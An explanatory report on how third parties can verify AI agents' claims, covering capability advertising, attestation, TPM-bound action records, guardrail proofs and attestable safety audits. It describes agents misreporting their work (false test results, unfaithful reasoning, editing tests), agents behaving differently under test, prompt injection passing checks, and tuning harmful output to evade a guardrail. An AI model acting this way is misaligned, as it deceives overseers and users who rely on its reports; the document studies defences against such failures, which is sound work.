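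Many models write out their reasoning before each step, but that reasoning may leave out why the model acted. Smyth and colleagues point to work by Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025) on explanations that omit what actually drove the model's answer. Sethi and colleagues saw a related fault in some responses, which correctly marked a missing value as FAILED but gave a false explanation directly below for why it was missing.

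An agent's written reasoning is better evidence that its report is false than that it is true. If an agent writes that it found no dose and then reports one, the reasoning is strong evidence that the report is false, and a monitor that reads it can catch the discrepancy. Reasoning without such a note is very weak evidence that the report is true, because the same text could come from an agent that did the work, one that wrongly believed it had, or one that left the relevant step out of its reasoning.

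## What agents tell other agents about themselves

An agent that uses another organisation's agent has even less evidence to check than a user, who can at least look at the tool records. Suppose the software company's coding agent wants an outside agent to review its billing change for security faults. A public registry lists several that advertise security reviews, but the coding agent cannot see their models, prompts or logs. One of them might return a fluent, well-organised review that is wrong, and the coding agent could not tell from the reply.

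Two protocols give such advertisements a standard form. Under Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), a server lists its tools, each with a name, a description and the format of its inputs and outputs. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills. Both show a caller how to make a request, but neither has a field for how often the result is correct, what evidence supports the claim, or when the claim expires, as Mittal (2026) points out in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*. A careful reviewing agent can therefore publish the same card as a careless one.

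### How unverifiable claims drive out good agents

Mittal argues that this turns a registry of agents into what the economist George Akerlof in 1970 called a market for "lemons" (American slang for bad used cars). Buyers who can't judge quality will pay only an average price, which is too low for the best sellers, so they leave and the average quality falls.

The figures below are illustrative, and only the two rates of correct work come from Mittal, who uses them in a simulation. The assumptions are that a correct review is worth $10 to a caller and a wrong one nothing, that callers pay what they expect a review to be worth, and that half of the available agents are good.

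| | Good agent | Poor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that are correct | 92% | 55% |
| Cost of producing a review | $7.50 | $4.50 |
| Price if callers can tell them apart | $9.20 | $5.50 |
| Profit if callers can tell them apart | $1.70 | $1.00 |
| Price if callers cannot | $7.35 | $7.35 |
| Profit if callers cannot | −$0.15 | $2.85 |

Good agents lose 15 cents on every review sold at the average price, so their owners withdraw them. Only poor agents remain, and the price falls to $5.50. A caller who would have paid $9.20 for a good review can no longer buy one.

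This outcome depends on the share of good agents. If 90% of the agents were good, the average price would be $8.83, and good agents would cover their costs. But any provider could then save $3.00 a review by switching to a cheaper model and dropping its checks, and still receive $8.83 because callers would not see the difference. If every provider does this, the price again falls to $5.50. Each then earns $1.00 a review, less than the $1.33 it earned when it did good work.

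Better wording on the agent card would not help. If a phrase led callers to expect better work, poor providers could copy it for free, and callers could no longer use it to tell good providers from poor ones. Mittal proves this for any advertisement that costs nothing to make and that nobody checks.

The proof is sound under its assumptions, but callers in a real market also learn from past results and from providers' names. Mittal reports no measurements of a real agent market, so how far such markets have decayed is unknown. In his simulation, reliability falls to 55% within a few rounds, but the simulation used no language model, and he says its figures are not evidence about real systems.

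The lemons-market argument also assumes that sellers know their own quality, yet Mittal describes the typical overclaim as sincere, with the model faithfully reporting a mistaken belief about itself. The argument about cutting costs still holds, because a provider that doesn't know how accurate its agent is can still see that money spent on accuracy earns nothing. The argument about good agents leaving the market is weaker if their owners can't tell that they are good.

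Mittal's remedy is a "Trust Layer", thin software that would sit above MCP and A2A. It would let callers screen an unknown agent using the agent's signed description of itself, the caller's own challenges, and attestations from third parties. It would also keep a record of each agent's past results.

### Signed self-descriptions, identity binding and agent IDs

Instead of a general claim such as "I review code for security faults", an agent would publish specific details about its performance and limits. In Mittal's example, the description of an agent that summarises contract clauses gives a reliability of about 0.91 on a named benchmark of stated size and date, and includes a warning that accuracy falls on texts longer than roughly eight thousand tokens (words or word fragments). It also names the version of the underlying model and expires after thirty days. The most important field points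 to the evidence, because anyone can claim a reliability of 0.91.

The provider signs this description, which shows who made the claim but not that it is true. The signature would still verify if the true figure were 0.55. A2A already lets agents sign their cards, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that the signature protects only the card's integrity. They also point out that model cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's training and test results, give no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one described.

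A signature can make someone answerable for the claim if the key leads to a person or company. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding, which means authenticating a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a car's licence plate. The identity need not be public. An intermediary could hold it and release it only for legal action, or confirm only that a real person is responsible. If the security review was invented, the software company would then have someone to pursue, which gives the provider a reason to be careful before it signs "0.91".

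Chan and colleagues also propose agent IDs, each of which uniquely identifies one running instance of an agent, with its own history, tools and user. Each instance needs its own ID because two copies of the same model can have different users and behave differently. The ID can hold the agent's certificates and a link to the responsible party. It could also tie subagents to the agent that created them, so that nobody could hide a harmful task by splitting it up. But thieves can steal IDs, and attackers can use an ID that many services log to work out which agents are worth targeting.

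### Challenges and third-party tests

A caller can test an agent before trusting it. Mittal's second tool is the challenge, a task whose answer the caller already knows. For example, the coding agent might send the reviewer a file with a planted fault and see whether the review mentions it.

Mittal estimates that each new pairing of provider and task requires, at worst, one extra call. That seems too low, because at the rates in the example a poor agent would pass a single challenge 55% of the time. If the caller sent ten challenges and required eight correct answers, about 96% of good agents and about 10% of poor ones would pass. At the average price of $7.35, those ten reviews would cost $73.50 to protect a job worth $10. Testing this much makes sense only for a caller with a lot of work to hand out.

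With the third tool, an independent attester tests the agent once and signs the result, so callers don't each have to test it themselves. Chan and colleagues propose something similar called certification, which covers the tools for making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, how much autonomy it has, or how it handles sensitive information. The caller has to check both that the claim is true and that the certificate belongs to the agent it is dealing with. Chan and colleagues add that a certificate should contain only what someone can feasibly know, which would rule out a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule.

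When does a certificate separate good agents from poor ones? In Mittal's model, g is what a poor agent gains by passing as a good one, c_H is what the certificate costs a good agent, and c is the additional cost to a poor agent. Good agents obtain the certificate and poor ones do without it when

c_H ≤ g and c > g − c_H

In the example, g is $3.70, the difference between the two prices. If a good agent pays 50 cents a review for the certificate, a poor agent must have to pay at least $3.20 more than that to fake it. The certificate also can't cost a good agent more than 70 cents a review. Good work costs $3.00 more per review than poor work, so above that limit providers would earn more by doing poor work without the certificate.

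A record of past results raises the cost of overclaiming further, because an agent that gets caught loses future business. Mittal estimates this loss as roughly

δ/(1 − δ) × p × g

where δ is the weight a provider gives to the next period's income relative to this period's, and p is the chance of detection in each period. With δ at 0.9 and p at 0.2, the loss is $6.66, well above the $3.70 gain. With p at 0.1 it is $3.33, and overclaiming pays. A provider that can return under a new name loses nothing in either case.

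Chan and colleagues describe how certification failed at TRUSTe (later TrustArc), which sold privacy seals to websites and often did none of the checks it claimed to do. They cite evidence from Edelman (2009) that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. In Mittal's terms, c was close to zero. A seal that costs bad sites no more than good ones probably appeals most to sites with the most to hide.

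This is why Mittal wants the attester to act as a notary and publish a signed transcript of the test, rather than a verdict. A verdict such as "this agent is good" only moves the caller's trust from the provider to the attester. The transcript would name the public benchmark and the random seed, so that anyone could repeat the test and catch an invented result. Running the test inside a TEE would be another way to show that it took place. The transcripts would go into a public, append-only log. Mittal's precedent is Certificate Transparency, which logs the certificates that vouch for websites so that others can spot improper ones. An attester could also post a bond, which a harmed caller would receive if a repeat of the test showed inflated results. Callers would also compare each attester's predictions with the work they got.

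He concedes that this leaves three problems:

- Collusion between a provider and an attester still pays for a while, until callers have seen enough bad work to notice.
- Repeating tests costs money, and a repeat exposes a fabricated result but not a biased choice of tests. An attester could run only the benchmarks on which its client does well, and every transcript would be accurate.
- Some abilities can't be retested cheaply, because outputs vary from run to run or the test questions are private. The caller is then back to taking the attester's word.

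The last two problems are hard to solve together. If anyone can repeat a test, a provider can prepare for it. Keeping the questions private would prevent this, but it would also make the transcript impossible to check. A transcript also describes only the agent that took the test. Mittal would treat any change of model as invalidating the earlier evidence, but the caller usually learns of a change only if the provider declares it.

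Sometimes the caller doesn't need any of this, because it can check the agent's work directly. Chan and colleagues give the example of a software agent whose code the counterparty can verify by running other software. The caller can't check a security review this way, because a fault the reviewer missed looks the same to the caller as no fault.

### Where an attester is available

Whether a caller can find an attester depends on what the two organisations have already agreed. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

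Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. If the software company ran the security reviewer, it could inspect the reviewer's model and prompt directly, so what the reviewer advertised about itself would hardly matter.

Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, by agreement among themselves or as the terms of a marketplace. The rules can name an attester, require joint testing and set up a shared identity system. They can also require participants to sign records of what their agents do, which commits each participant to the accuracy of its records.

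In open environments, there is no widely trusted issuer of credentials for agents, although the technical standards for portable, signed credentials are mature. A commercial platform can issue identities to its own agents but has no incentive to do so for anyone else's, and an agent that somebody runs on their own computer has no comparable issuer. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free, automated certificates. Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central provider, because there is no reliable way to tell everyone who might check it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which works poorly for long-running agents.

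Attestation is therefore hardest to get where callers need it most. Mittal answers that a caller who trusts no attester can still run its own challenges and learn from its own results. The challenges still work in an open environment, but learning from results requires agents to keep the same identity, which they don't have to do there. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. An owner with many agents can have them praise each other, or abandon an agent's name once it has a bad record.

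Reid and colleagues note that even the challenges have limits. A single success demonstrates an ability, but no practical amount of testing can rule out one that the other side wants to hide, and an agent may behave well in a test and differently on the job. They recommend treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. For the software company, that could mean sending the reviewer a copy of the code without passwords or customer data, and treating the review as advice.

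### Comparing an agent with its approved configuration

A federation can at least check whether an agent has changed since somebody approved it. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a system for this in which each organisation runs its own certificate authority, which may issue certificates only to that organisation's agents. The organisations exchange public keys in advance, so they don't need a common authority. A checkpoint outside the model examines each request before the agent acts on it.

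The checkpoint verifies identities and certificates, and compares the running model, the agent's web-search tool, and a hash of the agent's system prompt with approved values. It identifies the tool by its module and function name, so a rewritten function that kept the old name would presumably pass.

Nguyen and Husain tested ATI in a simulated federation of eight organisations. They ran most attacks 75 times, across five models and five wordings, and a panel of language models judged whether each attempt had been stopped.

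| Attack | Stopped with no checks | Stopped with all checks |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model | 0% | 100% |
| Replacing the search tool | 79% | 100% |
| Altering the system prompt | 27% | 100% |
| Hiding instructions in data the agent reads | 51% | 52% |
| All 14 attacks | 43% | 84% |

The model swap most closely resembles the lemons problem. The substitute, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did the job, and nothing in its behaviour revealed the swap. Without the checkpoint's comparison, no attempt was caught. Prompt injection (instructions hidden in data) got through about as often with the checkpoint as without it, because it changes nothing that the checkpoint compares.

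The 100% figures show only that when the experimenters changed a value, a program that could read the true value detected the change. Nguyen and Husain describe the checks as "simple comparisons and hashes done in the same process, not signed reports". They explain that a signature would have added nothing because the simulation had no separate, untrusted party to produce the measurement. In real delegation, the other organisation is that party, so the experiment leaves out the hardest part of the problem.

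The simulation also checks an agent's configuration only once, when a request first enters the federation. If the first agent passes the work to another office or organisation, nobody checks the receiving agent's configuration, although rules on database access still apply to every call. Delegated work often involves more than one handoff, and errors accumulate. Mittal calculates that a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time, gives a correct final answer only about 61% of the time if their errors are independent.

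Nguyen and Husain have separately released a software package that does use signed reports. An organisation's certificate authority writes the approved model, tools and prompt hash into its agent's identity token. Each request carries a signed report of what the agent is running, and the receiving organisation compares the report with the token. The attack results come from the simulation, not this package. The package checks the agent that makes a request, so the software company, which wants to check the agent that answers, would need the same exchange in the other direction.

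The agent's own organisation sets the approved values, so a match does not show that the agent is any good. It would be more useful if an attester's transcript included digests of the model, prompt and tools that the attester tested. If the agent then had to report the same digests when it accepted a job, its provider could no longer pass the test with a strong model and then use a cheap one. But the agent's host produces the report, and Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify it. In the lemons market, the host may belong to the provider that would save money by swapping models. Nguyen and Husain suggest backing the report with a TPM or a TEE, but they have not yet built this.

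## A signed action record tied to the machine's state

Sokolov devised a way to link a signed record of a single action, written by the agent's runtime (the harness and its supporting software), to a TPM quote, and tested it on an emulated chip. He compares the record to a logbook that an aircraft's crew writes, and the quote to a flight recorder, which the manufacturer seals and an independent investigator opens. The comparison slightly overstates what a quote shows, because a flight recorder captures the flight itself and a quote describes only the software that was measured.

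### What the record contains

For the invented coding agent's test run, Sokolov's action evidence package would contain:

- the action, which was to run the test program on one version of the billing code;
- whoever or whatever authorised it, such as a manager, a delegated credential or an automated policy check;
- the inputs and tool calls, here 200 test commands and their results;
- the outcome, "200 tests passed";
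- a hash of the previous record.

*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) proposes standard fields for such records. It is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that individuals can submit to the IETF, and no IETF working group has adopted it. Most of the proposed fields hold digests of the approval, the action and the outcome, so a company could show a customer the record without handing over its code. But a digest does not hide content that is easy to guess, because a customer who suspects that the outcome was "200 tests passed" can hash those words and compare the digests. Both sides also need to agree on the exact bytes, because an extra space changes the digest.

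The link to the previous record makes later edits visible. If someone alters record 7, its digest no longer matches the one stored in record 8. The draft notes that an operator can still delete the most recent records, because those that remain form a valid chain, or keep two chains and show one to its customer and the other to its auditor. Anyone with the signing key can also change record 7 and rebuild every later record to match, and only someone with an older copy would notice.

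A chain of records can be false when written, even if no one edits it afterward. Suppose someone changes one line of the harness so that it writes "200 tests passed" after every run, whatever the result. An auditor finds a valid signature, a current approval, 200 plausible tool calls and an unbroken link to the previous record. These checks all succeed because the altered harness still has the signing key.

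### Binding the outcome to a quote

Sokolov's method uses a field in the quote for "qualifying data", bytes that a program supplies and the TPM signs without interpreting them. In the example it would work as follows:

1. While the machine loads its software, the measuring code extends the TPM's registers. One register, R₃, receives the digest of the model.
2. The verifier sends a fresh nonce, n.
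3. When the tests end, the harness writes the record and computes h = H(outcome).
4. The harness gives h and n to the TPM as qualifying data.
5. The TPM signs them together with a digest of the registers, using an attestation key that never leaves the chip:

quote = Sign(H(R₀ ∥ R₁ ∥ R₂ ∥ R₃), h ∥ n)

The verifier then checks the signature, compares the registers with its reference values, and confirms that n is the nonce it sent. Finally, it hashes the outcome in the record it received and compares the result with h.

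These checks would catch several kinds of tampering. If the run ended with 140 passes and 60 failures, and a manager later changes the record to 200 passes and re-signs it with the harness's key, the new outcome does not hash to h. The manager would need another quote, and the verifier should accept only one quote per nonce. If the hosting company substituted a cheaper model before loading, R₃ differs from its reference value. If the harness sends a quote from last week's successful run, it contains the wrong nonce.

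Sokolov acknowledges that none of these components is new. Intel's SGX, an older TEE, has a user-data field that serves the same purpose, and the Keylime system already checks TPM quotes from servers continuously. He claims novelty only for joining an agent's action record to these components and giving a single verdict on both.

### Authorised but contested

The verdict has two parts. The record and the company's policy determine whether the action was authorised, unauthorised or, if the record is too incomplete or ambiguous to tell, indeterminate. The quote determines whether the machine's state is attested, contested or expired. The state is attested if the measurements match the reference values and contested if they do not. It is expired if the quote is stale, or if something needed to judge the quote, such as a signing key or a reference value, has lapsed.

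| What happened in the example | Action | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| The manager approved the run, and the approved software was loaded | Authorised | Attested |
| The manager approved the run, but someone had swapped the model | Authorised | Contested |
| The manager approved the run, but the harness sent last week's quote | Authorised | Expired |
| The agent ran the tests under a withdrawn approval | Unauthorised | Attested |
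| The record omits the approval | Indeterminate | Attested |

Sokolov considers "authorised but contested" the most interesting failure. An auditor with only the record would approve the run, because its paperwork is in order. An engineer with only the quote would know that the machine had unexpected software on it, but not that the company had relied on that machine to approve a release. Together, the record and the quote identify a particular decision that depended on a machine whose software is in doubt. They also give positive evidence of a discrepancy, which a missing log or an expired certificate would not.

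A contested verdict does not prove wrongdoing. A firmware update or an edited setting also changes a register, so if a company forgets to update its reference values, honest runs will be marked as contested. If these false alarms are frequent, staff may start to ignore the verdict when it matters.

The scheme also has no term for a machine that produces no quote, since all three machine verdicts presuppose one. The results format that Sokolov maps them to has a level for "no conclusion", which a release system would have to treat as a refusal. Otherwise an operator with something to hide could leave the quote out.

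### Four cases on an emulated chip

Sokolov tested the binding on one developer's workstation with swtpm, a program that imitates a TPM. He simulated a measured boot, made up an action record, and ran four test cases.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Approved state and a fresh nonce | Attested |
| A different digest in the model's register | Contested, with a valid signature |
| The first quote sent again in answer to a new nonce | Expired |
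| A forged outcome presented with the first quote | Rejected |

The results match the design, as expected unless the code had a bug. The experiment shows that ordinary TPM tools can perform the binding, but it provides little evidence about how well the scheme would resist an attacker.

One reason is that the experiment used an emulator. A TPM is meant to keep its key out of reach of the machine's owner, but an emulator keeps the key in ordinary software. Sokolov also extended the model's register with a labelled digest as a stand-in and never hashed a real model file, so the experiment did not address the practical problem of measuring hundreds of gigabytes of weights each time a server loads them. No agent took part, and the experiment did not test the other half of the verdict because the record was authorised by construction. The verifier was a minimal program that checked the signature,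 the nonce and the registers, but not whether the key belonged to a genuine chip.

All of the work is also by one author at the Tyche Institute, a small Estonian research body that develops its own framework for attesting agents. No independent group appears to have repeated his results.

### The same idea in a working verifier

Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, replaced the minimal verifier with Veraison, an open-source verifier that the chip designer Arm started and the Linux Foundation now hosts. He still used an emulated TPM, but this time he extended register 4 with the hash of the outcome and used the qualifying data only for the nonce. Veraison accepted the good quote and rejected two others, one with a different outcome in register 4 and one in which he had flipped a single byte.

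The more useful result was a fault in Veraison. When Sokolov read the source code for the TPM scheme he was using, he found that it never compares the nonce Veraison sends at the start of each session with the one inside the quote. Anyone who captured one good quote could therefore present it again later, even if the machine had changed since. Veraison still repeats the session nonce in its signed result, which makes it look as if freshness had been checked. The scheme ignores the quote's qualifying data altogether, so it would also have missed a forged outcome in his first experiment, which put the outcome's hash in that field.

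According to his reading of the code, a second TPM scheme in Veraison has the same gap, while the three schemes he examined for other kinds of hardware do compare the nonces. In his repair, the scheme extracts the nonce from the quote, and a policy rule compares it with the session's nonce. With this repair, Veraison accepted a quote in its own session and rejected the same bytes in a new one. He reported the fault on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor to Veraison proposed a change that extracts the nonce and adds tests for replay, but leaves out the policy rule.

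Before the Veraison run, Sokolov gave the verifier a reference value that already included the correct outcome. A real deployment could not do this, because a company that wants to learn whether its tests passed cannot supply the answer in advance, and each new record would need a new reference value. Sokolov's draft proposes that the company approve only the register's value before the record is added. The machine then logs the record's digest and extends the register with it, and the verifier repeats that extension from the approved value, as it would with a boot log. The result, combined with the other registers, should give the digest that the TPM signed. Under the draft, the machine also puts a digest of the nonce and the record into the qualifying data, which ties the quote to the current session.

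Unlike the qualifying data alone, a register only accumulates, so a verifier that checks the tenth record since the machine started also needs the digests of the first nine. This also means the operator cannot drop record 9 without detection, because the remaining digests would no longer produce the signed value. That closes one of the gaps in an ordinary hash chain, but only for records that the harness put into the register.

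Neither experiment used a physical TPM. Sokolov planned a run on a laptop with a real chip for an IETF event in Vienna in July 2026, but the draft's 31 August version describes only the emulated runs.

### Why rerunning the model may not reproduce the outcome

A checker usually cannot confirm a record by giving the same model the same input and comparing the results. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and most systems then pick one at random according to those probabilities, so a second run can produce different text and lead an agent to choose different actions.

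The binding still holds when the model samples randomly. The quote commits the machine to one outcome, however the model arrived at it, and a checker can detect any later change to that outcome. But the checker can no longer derive the outcome independently. According to Sokolov, the binding shows that this outcome was bound to this attested state, but not that it is the only output the model could give for that input.

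To make a rerun possible, the operator would have to include in the attested state the sampling settings and the random number generator's internal state at the start of the run. The seed (the number that starts the generator) can replace that internal state only if the operator resets the generator before each run and always uses the same algorithm.

Even then, arithmetic can make two runs diverge. Computers round each result, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying model outputs, explains that the order inside a language model often depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which changes from moment to moment. A tiny difference can change which word the model picks, and everything after that word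 may then differ.

Engineers can remove much of this variation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text at normal speed, recomputes it in batches of a fixed shape so that the additions follow a consistent order, and rolls back where the two results differ. *EigenAI* (2026), written by the developers of the service of that name, claims that the service produces bit-for-bit identical output when the model, hardware architecture, prompt, seed and decoding settings are fixed. Independent parties can then settle a dispute by rerunning the request and checking that the outputs match exactly. Where providers use different chips or software, *DiFR* predicts that checkers will still need statistical tests that tolerate small numerical differences.

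An exact rerun of the model is only limited evidence that an agent's report is true. The agent's later steps depend on what its tools returned, so the checker would have to feed the recorded tool results back to the model. If the harness had invented those results, the model would reproduce the same false report. In the billing example, the company would do better to rerun the 200 tests on the same version of the code, which takes fewer resources than reproducing the model's computation and tests the claim that the company cares about.

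### If the recorded outcome is false

The binding protects an outcome only after the harness hashes it. If the outcome was already false, the TPM still signs its hash, and the verifier returns "authorised" and "attested".

This could happen without an attacker. Suppose an agent runs 140 tests but writes "200 tests passed" in its closing message, and the harness records the outcome from that message. The record then contains a false claim with a hardware signature, which may make readers trust it more than they would have trusted the message alone. A better harness would take the outcome from the test program's output and exit code (the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded). The agent's message would then not affect the recorded outcome, although an agent that can edit the tests could still change what a pass means.

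The quote exposes a harness altered to write false outcomes only if the machine measured the harness when loading it. In the Veraison run, the registers held labels for the firmware, bootloader and kernel, and the hash of the outcome, so an altered harness would have gone unnoticed. Measuring the harness would close that gap but would not help against an attacker who takes control after it has loaded, because the registers would still hold the approved values. Sokolov's threat model assumes an adversary who controls the runtime, can write any record and can request quotes. He shows that this adversary cannot replace an outcome that a quote already covers. The adversary could still write a false outcome and then request a genuine quote that covers it.

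The Internet-Draft's wording has become more cautious on this point. In June 2026, Sokolov's first version described the package as a record of an action a system had taken. By the end of August, he described it as a record that "reports" an action, and added that the composition does not turn a self-reported outcome into an independently observed fact. He notes that a physical TPM would protect the signing key better but would still prove only that the supplied digest went into the signed state.

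His payment example shows that records the relying party has observed itself can provide better evidence of an outcome. A person authorises an agent to pay one supplier up to a fixed amount before a deadline. The action record holds digests of that authority, the payment instruction and the payment service's reply. Before accepting the record, the relying party checks that the supplier and amount are within the limits, that nobody has already used the same action identifier, and that the digests match the records it has observed. An agent that invented a payment would fail the last check, because the payment service would have no matching transaction.

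A test run inside the company has no such counterparty, so the company would have to create one, for example by running the tests on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach, or by having the operating system record which programs ran. The bound record would still be useful for comparison. If the separate machine reported 140 passes, the company would have a signed claim of 200 passes that the operator could no longer revise, along with measurements of the software loaded when the harness made that claim.

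## Proof that a guardrail or a safety test ran

Someone who uses another company's agent often wants to know whether one advertised claim is true, such as that a guardrail checks every reply or that the model passed a safety test, and may not need a record of everything the agent did. A developer who switches the guardrail off to save time, or misconfigures it, can still advertise it, and users may not notice. The developer could settle the question by publishing the whole agent, but its prompts and tools may be what the developer sells.

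*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can keep an agent private and still prove that a particular guardrail ran.

### A public guardrail around a private agent

The method relies on the order in which a TEE loads its contents. The TEE first loads a public program, f, which includes the guardrail, its settings and the code that carries messages between the user, the agent and its tools. It then measures f to get a digest, m. The developer loads the private agent only after this measurement, and f handles it as secret data. Anyone can therefore download f, build it and compute m without knowing the agent's prompts.

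When a user sends a message x, f passes the agent's inputs, tool calls and output through the guardrail and releases a reply r. It then asks the TEE to sign a document that contains m and a commitment to the exchange:

d = Hash(x, r)

The user makes three checks:

1. The signature must trace back to the TEE's operator or manufacturer. If it does, a genuine TEE produced the document and nobody has altered it since.
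2. The value of m must equal the digest of the published program. If it does, the TEE loaded that program, with that guardrail and those settings.
3. Hashing the user's own message with the reply must give d. If it does, this reply came out of that program in answer to this message, and the developer has not attached a valid document to a different answer.

If f can skip the guardrail, these checks don't establish that the guardrail ran. Someone has to read the source code to rule this out, and most users will leave that to others.

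Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Sahara AI, built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages for its owner. They ran it in Nitro Enclaves, a TEE on Amazon's cloud, so users also have to trust Amazon. OpenClaw's settings allow it to reach a language model only through a small local server inside the enclave, and this server applies the guardrail. The models ran on outside services, so m covers the calls to them but not their weights.

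The researchers then simulated tampering. Changing a line of the guardrail's code produced the wrong m in all 10 trials. Changing a random byte of the signed document invalidated the signature in all 100 trials, and changing the reply produced a mismatch with d in all 100. These results confirm that the software works as designed, since each attack altered something that a hash or signature covers. None of these trials tested whether a harmful reply could get past an unaltered guardrail.

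The delay was measured with two guardrails. Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies content as safe or unsafe, checked messages from the ToxicChat dataset. Loki, a fact-checking program, extracted claims from the agent's answers and looked them up on the web.

| Step | In the TEE | Outside it | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.55 s | 0.42 s | 29.7% |
| Writing the reply | 2.83 s | 2.05 s | 38.0% |
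| Loki fact check | 20.41 s | 15.96 s | 27.8% |
| Writing the reply | 2.41 s | 1.93 s | 24.8% |

Producing the signed document took another 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. In total, a user would wait about one second longer with Llama Guard 3 and five seconds longer with Loki, which is slow even without a TEE.

The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for the small ordinary instance Jin and colleagues compared it with. Nitro Enclaves require a larger machine because they keep the guardrail's entire software in memory. Over a 30-day month, the server would cost about $138 and the small instance about $7.50, before any fees for the models. A business could easily afford this, but a hobbyist with a free chatbot might not want to pay it.

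### Why proof of execution is not proof of safety

A guardrail can run on every reply and still miss much of what it is meant to stop. In the tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content (a recall of 0.54). An unsafe reply that it missed would still reach the user with a valid proof that the guardrail ran.

About 13% of the items it classified as safe were unsafe. Judging by the published rates, unsafe items made up nearly a quarter of the test set, so the figure would probably be lower for ordinary conversation. Loki caught 81% of false claims but also rejected 39% of true ones.

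How much a proof of execution shows depends on the kind of guardrail. Suppose the invented coding agent has a guardrail that rejects any command to edit the test files. The guardrail's behaviour follows from its code, so proof that it checked every command is good evidence that the agent did not change the tests with such a command. Llama Guard 3 is a language model, and its behaviour can't be predicted from its code in the same way, so proof that it ran has to be read together with its measured error rates.

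Those error rates also come from ordinary test data, but a dishonest developer can study a public guardrail in advance and build an agent whose harmful replies the guardrail tends to accept. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof that its guardrail ran. They advise users to insist on guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly, and they warn developers not to advertise the proof as evidence that an agent is safe.

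The wrapper program, f, is another possible weakness. The private agent runs inside the same enclave and m does not cover it, so a flaw in f might let the agent bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest that f should accept only text from the developer, such as prompts, and no programs. Sahara AI's *ClawGuard*, a post introducing the system, likewise assumes that nobody can run arbitrary commands inside the enclave. This condition is hard for a coding agent to meet because it has to run commands, so its developer would probably have to put the tools on a separate machine.

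Users may also take the proof to cover more than it does. Sahara AI's *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents* describes an imaginary finance assistant advertised as safety-first, fact-checked and neutral. The attested guardrail checks facts, so a valid proof would not be evidence that the assistant is neutral.

A demonstration on the messaging service Telegram shows how easily a self-report can reappear in an attested system. A user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The agent advised against it and added a short summary of the attestation, including the line "tee_verified: true". That line is part of the agent's own message, so by itself it is no stronger evidence than any other self-report. The evidence is the full signed document, which the user can request with a separate command and which the local server inserts without involving the model. The Telegram version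 commits only to the reply, with d = Hash(r), so a document for a short answer such as "No" would fit many different questions.

### A safety test tied to the model's hash

A guardrail acts on each reply, while a safety test examines the model in advance. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, address the case where the developer and the auditor do not trust each other. The developer will not hand over the model's weights. The auditor will not hand over the test questions, because the developer could prepare the model for them. Their solution is to run the test in a TEE that neither side can look into:

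1. The TEE starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key, and attests to both.
2. The developer and the auditor check this attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions.
3. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements, and produces one overall result, R.
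4. It signs a statement that links the hash of the weights and the hash of the test to R, publishes the statement in a public log, and shuts down.
5. When the developer later offers the model to users, another TEE retrieves the statement and hashes the weights that the developer loads. If the hash differs from the one in the statement, this TEE shuts down.
6. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links the model, the user's prompt, the reply and R.

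Steps 5 and 6 link the published result to the model that users interact with. Otsuka and colleagues found that model cards lack this link.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Nitro Enclaves have limited memory and no access to a graphics processor (GPU), so the researchers ran the model on an ordinary processor and compressed it by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: one of multiple-choice questions, one that asks for summaries, and ToxicChat.

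| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model, no enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers correct | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave did not noticeably distort the results, since random sampling accounts for the small differences between the first two columns. Running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as on the same kind of processor without one, and about 48 times as much as on the GPU. The lower figure of 21.7 times in the paper's introduction compares the processor without an enclave to the GPU. At 1.84 tokens a second, a 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes, which is tolerable for a short test but too slow for serving users. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs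 with TEE support could reduce the overhead to about five times.

Compression also weakens the guarantee. The design lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with another signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. That statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the prototype, their multiple-choice scores differed by 7.5 percentage points, although they also differed in how much text they could process at once.

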